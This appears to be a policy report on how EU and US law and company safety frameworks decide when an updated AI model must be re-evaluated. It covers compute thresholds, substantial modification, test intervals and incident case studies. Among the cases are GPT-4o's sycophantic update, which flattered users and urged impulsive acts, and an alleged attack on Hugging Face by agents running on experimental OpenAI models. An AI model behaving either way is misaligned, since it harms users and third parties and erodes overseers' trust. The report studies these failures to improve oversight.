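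For distillation, they suggest that regulators either apply the threshold's duties to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 in the EU. The first option would close the hidden-teacher route regardless of how many small steps the developer took. It could also reach very small developers, such as the team of six that built Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

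They propose to account for inference by converting extra computation per request into training compute. Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation would count as roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26. Because the conversion applies to each request separately, a model would not cross the threshold merely by becoming popular. Ord's more basic objection is that a training threshold regulates a dangerous object, while this threshold would depend on how someone used it. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

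These repairs also cover only one technique at a time. A provider might fine-tune a model with 10% of its original compute, distil a little from a stronger model and double the default reasoning time. Each change could stay below its own threshold. Adding them up would require a common unit, such as the "effective compute" that some company safety policies use. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute much harder to measure than training compute.

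Splitting the runs among companies defeats the 15% rule as easily as the one-third rule, since each company in the example contributes only 13%. Checking would also be difficult. Ansari points out that existing threshold regimes rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm that they have disclosed every run. Cloud companies keep billing records that would reveal a large training run, but each sees only its own customers. To add up work by separate companies, a regulator would need a running total that passed from one company to the next along with the weights. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal requires such a total.

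## Legal tests for when a changed model counts as new

Training compute measures how much work went into a change, not the effect of that change. Other legal tests depend on whether a company's change affects a model or system so much that it should go through oversight again. European law calls such a change a "substantial modification". California and New York require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but neither state's law defines the phrase.

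### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies this test to high-risk AI systems rather than to the models inside them. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or medical device, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. Before selling the system, the company that supplies it (the provider) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

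Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a later change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that under general EU product guidance the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider must give it the information and technical access it needs.

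Whoever changes a model has to make the first judgment about whether the change is substantial. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, but they may not hear about a change that the modifier considers minor. CERRE also finds no direct duty for an outside modifier to tell the original provider about a change.

None of these duties apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools. The date for systems built into other products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 96* page requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. It had not done so as of June, according to CERRE.

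Ferrario and Hatherley interpret the test as a rule for deciding whether a system is legally still the same one. Under this interpretation, a provider can retrain a system, or shift its accuracy between groups of people, and still have the same system. The provider must document and monitor such changes but doesn't need a new assessment, even though users may get different answers to the same question.

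### Hiring tools, hospitals and general assistants

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes very probably amount to a substantial modification, because they give the tool a new purpose and new functions that its assessment did not cover.

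Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify. The retailer might apply it to all its vacancies, or retrain it periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy across demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page, without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer version. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer on any of these changes. Much depends on what the vendor covered in the initial assessment, so a vendor that describes its system broadly there will face fewer reassessments.

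The hospital example in the same report shows how a change can spread. One system gives each patient a surgical risk score. A second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a different mix of patients, and the other two systems may be receiving inputs outside the range their makers validated them for. The ward alarm could therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

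A general-purpose assistant raises a more basic problem, because it has no initial conformity assessment to compare later changes with. Suppose a company licenses one for all its staff. Recruiters use it to summarise CVs, and some begin asking it to compare candidates systematically. At some point the assistant may be doing a high-risk job because of how employees use it, though no one decided on that change. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to AI agents for a similar reason, since an agent might enter a high-risk area on its own while pursuing a broader task.

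It can also be unclear whether a change has reached the market. Providers often A/B test updated versions on their users, as Cursor did with Composer. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE therefore argues that such an experiment could count either as development work on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which could require a new assessment if the system is high-risk.

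### Measuring how far a model has moved

The definition of substantial modification doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in a model's behaviour instead. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and its proposal is not the Commission's position.

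Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators test the original and the modified model on tasks of varying difficulty and estimate a score for each model in four cognitive domains. They then take the difference between the two models in each domain, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, and add up the results:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

where C is the original model's score and C′ the modified model's. If d exceeds a chosen limit, the modified model counts as new.

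Suppose a developer makes twelve updates, each raising one of the four scores by 0.1, and each score rises three times. Every score ends up 0.3 higher, so d is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, the same as the twelve steps added together. An alternative measure that takes only the largest change in any score would give 0.3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum partly because it can track a sequence of changes.

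The distances between successive versions add up to the total distance from the original only if each score keeps moving in one direction. If one update raises a score by 0.1 and the next lowers it by 0.1, the distances total 0.2 but the score is back where it started. A regulator measuring how far a model has moved would therefore do better to compare it directly with the original than to add up the distances between versions.

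The other direct method compares the two models' answers to each question in a multiple-choice test. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 85% of them. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They would both be wrong 4% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, which brings expected agreement to about 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57, where 1 would mean complete agreement. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final answers.)

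The two methods can give different results. In this example the models are equally accurate, so their capability profiles could be identical even though they answer 15% of the questions differently. If a model instead improved greatly on the hardest questions and answered the rest as before, its profile would change more than its item-by-item agreement.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks, and because item-by-item results depend heavily on the choice of test. But these profiles can miss changes that matter for safety. A model can keep the same capabilities and become more willing to use them harmfully, as CodeBot did when it learned to refuse less. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's propensities to its profile but leave that to future work. An item-by-item comparison on a set of harmful requests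 might detect such a change sooner.

Testing every modified model would be burdensome, so the experts also consider proxies, such as the cost of the modification, the compute or data it used, or the number of weights it changed. The Commission's one-third rule for outside modifiers is one such proxy. A single figure is unlikely to suit every technique, because some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The experts therefore propose calibrating proxies separately for each technique. To study quantization, for example, researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and check whether the number of bits predicts the change in the capability profile.

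Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for any of these measures. It would have to be above zero, since even an unchanged model's answers vary somewhat, but they see no technical fact that determines when a modified model becomes a new one, so they regard the choice as one of policy. They also lacked the data to inform that choice, in particular how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold.

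Their framework also covers only the model. It treats new prompts and tools as changes to the surrounding system, so the instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter and its code worse would not have counted as a change to the model.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

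The California Legislature defined "frontier model", "deploy" and "catastrophic risk", but not "substantially modified". Large developers state their own test for substantial modification in their safety frameworks. They must follow those frameworks, so a developer that wrote a clear definition would have to follow it. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to state a test.

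OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, doesn't state when a model becomes substantially modified. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These evaluations help it decide whether to update its report. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI gives one example of a reason to update, which is that further post-training has materially changed a model's capabilities. OpenAI doesn't explain in either passage how much change is material or which earlier version it would compare the model with.

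SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can modify a model extensively for its own use without having to publish a transparency report. Large developers must still send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unreleased models can still cause harm outside the company. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges that agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

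New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California and words its reporting requirement almost identically, again without defining "substantially modified". It is stricter in other respects, since large developers must describe their methods "in detail" and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to implement the law, and the Act's section on rulemaking may give the state a way to define "substantially modified" later.

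### The Astra allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune). The allegation concerned the content of OpenAI's reports. OpenAI's framework sets out three risk tiers in each of several categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but OpenAI published no tiers for Astra, GPT-5.6 or the preview of GPT-5.6.

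OpenAI had instead assessed the models under another of its policies, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

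The framework's text gives each side some support. OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and SB 53 requires the company to summarise assessments made under the framework. But OpenAI commits to estimating risk with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes the tiers for loss of control as largely exploratory.

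The dispute did not test the meaning of "substantially modified", because it was not about whether Astra was a new or a modified model. An earlier allegation shows how an argument over that phrase might go. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a Midas Project complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on when the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but rejected the Midas Project's interpretation. A company accused of missing a substantial modification could likewise defend itself with its own interpretation of a vague test it had written.

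### Federal access before release

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

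It is unclear whether the framework covers updates to models already on sale. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A 30-day window makes sense for a planned launch but would be hard to apply to frequent updates. If a company updated its model every month and the government used all 30 days, each version would be ready for release just as the next one entered review. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests the government can also intervene without waiting for a new release, but it would first need some reason to look at the model.

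### Twelve monthly updates

Suppose a large American developer sells a frontier model in Europe as part of a hiring tool, after the high-risk duties take effect. It updates the model every month for a year. Each update moves the capability profile by 0.1, as in the earlier example, and widens the gap in the tool's accuracy between men and women by half a percentage point. The developer did not plan these updates in its initial assessment and considers each one minor. After a year, the profile has moved by 1.2 and the accuracy gap has grown by six percentage points.

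For the profile test, the table assumes a limit of 0.5, which is purely illustrative.

| Test | Each update compared with the previous version | Each update compared with the original version |
|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | No new assessment | A new assessment once the wider gap affects compliance |
| Capability profile | Never a new model, since each step is 0.1 | A new model on the sixth update, at 0.6 |
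| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No new report | A new report once the total change is substantial |
| EU one-third rule | Does not apply to the developer's own updates | Does not apply to the developer's own updates |
| US federal framework | Unclear | Unclear |

The wording of the EU test supports both columns. The initial conformity assessment provides a fixed baseline, which favours comparison with the original. But the definition refers to "a change", in the singular, so a developer could assess twelve updates separately and conclude each time that a change of half a percentage point doesn't affect compliance. That conclusion is harder to defend for an update that takes the gap past a limit set in the initial assessment. CERRE recommends that guidelines include numerical thresholds where feasible, which would make such an update easier to identify.

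California's wording is somewhat better suited to gradual change because it refers to a modified "version" rather than a change. The December version is plainly a substantial modification of January's, however many steps separate them. But the developer could argue that the "existing frontier model" is November's, which differs only slightly. Neither state's law specifies which version to compare against, and the developer is the first to make the comparison.

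CERRE proposes a backstop for the EU test, in which the Commission's AI Office could arrange periodic reassessments of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. CERRE's series of reports had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, and it warns that the check would add to companies' compliance burden. A yearly check would catch the hiring tool after the twelfth update. By then, versions that no one had compared with the original would have ranked applicants for months. A quarterly check would shorten that period to three updates.

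## Checkpoints in company safety policies and the EU code of practice

AI companies tried periodic checks before CERRE proposed them for EU law. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks published in September 2023, called for new tests after a model had grown by a set amount or after a set number of months. Anthropic has since dropped the growth figure, and all three leading American developers now rely heavily on their own judgement of whether a model has changed enough to matter.

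### Effective compute and the calendar

Anthropic's early rule measured growth in effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older training methods. Effective compute rises with both the compute used in training and the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same arithmetic in a footnote.

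A developer can estimate effective compute from a model's performance. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their 15% rule, a model whose test loss is 10% lower than its predecessor's has about twice the effective compute (0.9^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.02), however much computation went into it. A fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to loss falling by about 19%.

The first policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools that might not show up in a compute figure. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

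Anthropic paired its fourfold testing interval with a safety buffer. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. If the sixfold estimate was right, a model that passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

Anthropic had trouble establishing the buffer. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to show a sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The October 2024 version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent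 testing over thoroughness.

### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has no compute checkpoint. Instead, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report must include the results of capability and alignment tests, but the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to repeat those tests on the latest version of a model.

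Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not define the phrase. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, settles questions of interpretation and approves each risk report with the chief executive.

Small gains add up under this rule because Anthropic compares each model with ones it has already analysed, not with the previous version. But the baseline rises with each published analysis, even one that is only part of a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. A cheaper model could also improve for months without needing its own analysis, as long as it stayed less capable than the company's best model.

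### OpenAI's current rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and the company's existing safeguards report does not address the risks tied to that threshold. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its staff use them. Another example is a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

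The list includes incremental updates and distilled models only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI would have to test an update at least briefly to discover such an increase. A long series of small, expected increases does not fit this description, though it might eventually make the earlier reports inapplicable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

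The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* already places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so later versions have no higher threshold to reach in that area, and the important question is whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient for them.

These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the check from release to training, but it would cover small updates only if a short run on an existing model counted as "frontier".

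### Google DeepMind's current rule

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest rule on accumulated change. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external deployment, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. After later training runs, Google compares various checkpoints with the last fully assessed one, so twenty small gains count together even if no version differs noticeably from the one before.

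The comparison draws on the model's size, its origins, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It requires a new full assessment if the model has gained meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The framework does not specify who decides this.

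Google treats all versions whose base capabilities come from the same foundational training run as one model (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A developer using this definition could therefore update a model gradually for years without the automatic assessment that a new model receives.

Google also ties the comparison to the end of a post-training run. Adding a new system prompt or search tool doesn't involve such a run, and a process like Cursor's five-hour loop has no obvious end. The conditions for a new assessment concern capability, so a model whose only change was that it refused fewer harmful requests would not meet them. Google could still respond to that change through its monitoring after release, which may lead it to revise its safeguards and its estimate of the remaining risk.

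Google has kept a form of safety buffer: an alert threshold below each critical capability level, meant to show that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. But the framework sets no date for that assessment. Google has to judge the buffer's size from how quickly it expects its models to improve, and may test more often if progress speeds up.

### The EU code's trigger points

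All three companies have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025, which providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and distinguishes lighter tests from full risk assessments.

Providers run the lighter tests, which can be automated, throughout a model's lifecycle. Each provider chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. The code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, users' access, inference compute, or the tools and other means of action the model has. A provider might test every four weeks, after each 10% increase in training compute, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool.

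These suggestions include several changes that a training-compute threshold misses, such as the new default reasoning level in Claude Code. However, a provider doesn't have to adopt every suggestion. OpenAI's public framework names two possible trigger points, a model update and a suspected change in risk, and neither is a date or an amount of compute.

The provider must complete a full assessment before first putting the model on the EU market. It must carry out another, and update its report to the Commission's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Further post-training, a new use of the model or a serious incident could do this. If the cause is a change the provider is making, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

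For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model. OpenAI describes this requirement as deciding every six months whether an update is necessary.

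Under the first exception, the provider has to decide whether the model has changed, which is a judgement that a deadline would otherwise avoid. At least the provider has to compare the model with its state at the last report, rather than with the previous version. OpenAI's summary of the exception mentions only material changes in capabilities, while the code also covers propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. The difference would matter for CodeBot, because its declining refusals are a change in how it tends to behave.

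The exception for a coming release should delay an update by no more than a month, but launches can be postponed. A larger gap opens after the launch, because the older model may no longer count among the provider's most capable once a stronger one is on the market. The six-month deadline would then stop applying to the older model, even if millions of people still used it and the provider still updated it.

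### Twenty-six weekly updates

Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model, reports the results and releases it in week 0. The developer then ships one update a week for six months, each after a short post-training run. Every update raises the model's effective compute by 2% and lowers its refusal rate on harmful requests by half a percentage point. By week 26, effective compute has risen by 67% (1.02^26 ≈ 1.67), and the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 85%.

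The table applies each company's rules as if this developer had adopted them.

| Rule | When a full evaluation falls due | What could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Week 13, under the three-month limit | Late completion |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Week 13, as an aim | The company's failure to meet its aim |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Week 26, under the six-month limit | Late completion |
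| Anthropic, now | Risk report by week 26, or a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable | Reliance on earlier test results in the report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed date | Gains that are small and expected, while earlier reports still seem to apply |
| Google DeepMind, now | No fixed date; due once the total gain is material and undermines the case for accepting the risks | A judgement that the gain does not undermine that case |
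| EU code | Before any update that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks; otherwise by week 26 | One of the three exceptions, or a stronger model already on the market |

The fall in refusals is probably the more serious change, but it would not by itself meet Anthropic's test for a separate analysis or Google's conditions for a new assessment. It should prompt a review of the safeguards under OpenAI's framework if the company finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The EU code applies most directly, because the original case for accepting the model's risks may well no longer hold if the model complies with 15% of harmful requests instead of 2%. Whether the provider acts before week 26 depends on whether it considers the combined effect of the updates.

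### What a time limit adds

In this example, a fourfold compute trigger alone would not require a test until week 71. It would require one within six months only if each update raised effective compute by at least about 5.5%. A time limit therefore covers much of what a compute rule misses. It also requires a test when nobody has noticed a change, or when the change comes from a prompt or a tool and adds no compute.

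A time limit caps how long a problem can go untested, but the wait can still be long. Suppose the developer considers any refusal rate below 95% unacceptable. The model falls below that level in week 7, and the six-month check begins in week 26. If the evaluation takes four weeks, the developer learns of the problem in week 30. By then it has shipped four more updates, if it has kept to its schedule. A three-month check would have revealed the problem in week 17.

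Reporting rules can lengthen the delay. Anthropic allows a risk report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If it changed a model 29 days before publishing one report, left that change out, and published the next report six months after the first, almost seven months would pass before a risk report covered the change. A separate analysis would come sooner only if the new version were significantly more capable.

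A fixed interval also covers more change when development speeds up. One sign that OpenAI would treat as Critical self-improvement is a generational gain, like the one from its o1 model to o3, every four weeks or so for several months. At that speed, a developer could go through six generations between two half-yearly checks. Shortening the interval may make evaluations less thorough, since Anthropic's teams found in 2024 that it was hard to do thorough ones every three months.

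The code's combination of frequent light tests and occasional full assessments is a reasonable response to that trade-off. If the developer in the example measured refusals every week and compared them with the week 0 figure, it could begin a full assessment in week 7, provided the light test could detect a fall of 3.5 points.

Full assessments alone could cover the months between checks only if the model started with enough margin. The time between the start of one assessment and the result of the next would have to be shorter than the time the model needed to use up that margin:

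interval between assessments + length of an assessment ≤ safety margin ÷ rate of change

The model starts three points above the limit and loses half a point a week, so the right-hand side is six weeks. With four-week assessments, the developer would have to begin a new one every two weeks, and more often as the margin shrank. The developer would also need to know the rate of change in advance. Anthropic's sixfold buffer depended on a similar prediction, which the company found it could not make with confidence.

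## Tests before release and the updates that follow

The time each assessment takes limits how often a developer can reassess a changing model. Whether reassessment is worth the effort depends on what the tests cover and how long their results stay true.

### What a test result covers

A pre-deployment evaluation shows how one version of a model behaved on a chosen set of tasks, under conditions that can be narrow. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. According to the system card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and its capability tests at the highest. It tested for disallowed content without the safeguards that surround the models in service, so those scores would stay the same if OpenAI later weakened a classifier.

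Two versions of Sol were in use at once under the same name. ChatGPT users got the August version, while programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July version. OpenAI added the month in its system card to tell them apart.

Tests can also cover only a sample of possible requests. If a model completes n test prompts without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3/n of similar prompts. After 3,000 clean results, that limit is one in a thousand, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion similar requests. The limit doesn't apply to requests unlike those tested. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

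Strictly, a test result holds only until someone changes the model or another part of the tested system, but developers often assume that a small change leaves most earlier results valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life, meaning that its results become less reliable as the model keeps learning.

### The time and labour of a full evaluation

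Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried it, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months. If each had spent only five days testing, that would be more than 500 working days, or about two years of work for one person.

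More recent evaluations rely heavily on automated tests but are still large. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards. The assessment of dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows about 70 pages on other subjects, including refusals, health advice and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, also evaluated Astra's alignment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's own tests simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

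OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, which was too often to fit several months of outside testing between them. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and an update to Sol and Luna on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports tests of that update for refusals, health advice, factual errors and deception, among other things. OpenAI can therefore test an update broadly within weeks, but it would struggle to repeat months of exploratory work by outsiders for each update.

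When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it expanded its automated evaluations because updates were becoming more frequent and depended less on major training runs, according to the newsletter AiNews. Automation makes a known test easy to repeat, but someone must first think of the test. Later that month, an update to GPT-4o changed a behaviour that OpenAI's release tests did not measure.

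### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

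The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main signal subtracts one point from a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. The answer loses 0.6 points with one change and 0.2 with two. With all three it gains 0.2, so training begins to encourage flattery, even though testing each change separately would not have shown this effect.

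OpenAI ran its usual checks on the combined update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable data and launched the update.

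The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick prompt edit is a reason to let companies make some changes without a long evaluation, since a rule that required weeks of tests before every change would also have delayed the repair.

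Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

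OpenAI did start its release process for this update, but it measured the wrong things. It also judged the change to be small before knowing its effects.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. In February, the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

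In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and stop employees from changing them without review.

In the July incident, Grok gave the antisemitic answers that led Willison to examine the published prompts. xAI traced the answers to an update to the software that feeds instructions to Grok. The update was active for about 16 hours, and xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

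A full evaluation of that model would not have prevented any of the three incidents, because the model itself had not changed. For the same reason, a trigger tied to new models could not fire. The second failure, in February and May, was that the people who should have decided whether the change was acceptable did not know about it. Review rules for prompts can help only if the software enforces them.

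### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes changes that nobody at the company intended. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was serving its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, which it tried to keep equivalent for users. On 5 August a fault began misdirecting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and their share peaked at 16% on 31 August.

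Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and others were simply worse than they should have been. Anthropic deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September. On 12 September it discovered that one fault also affected an older model, Opus 3, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It finished the remaining fixes by 18 September. The Decoder reported that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults.

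The early stage would have been hard to detect with an ordinary quality test. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a set of tasks and the fault lowers that to 50% on affected requests. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it couldn't reliably detect a fall that small. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the rate falls by 4.8 points, which the same test would probably detect. But a tester whose requests all went to healthy servers would see no fall at any stage.

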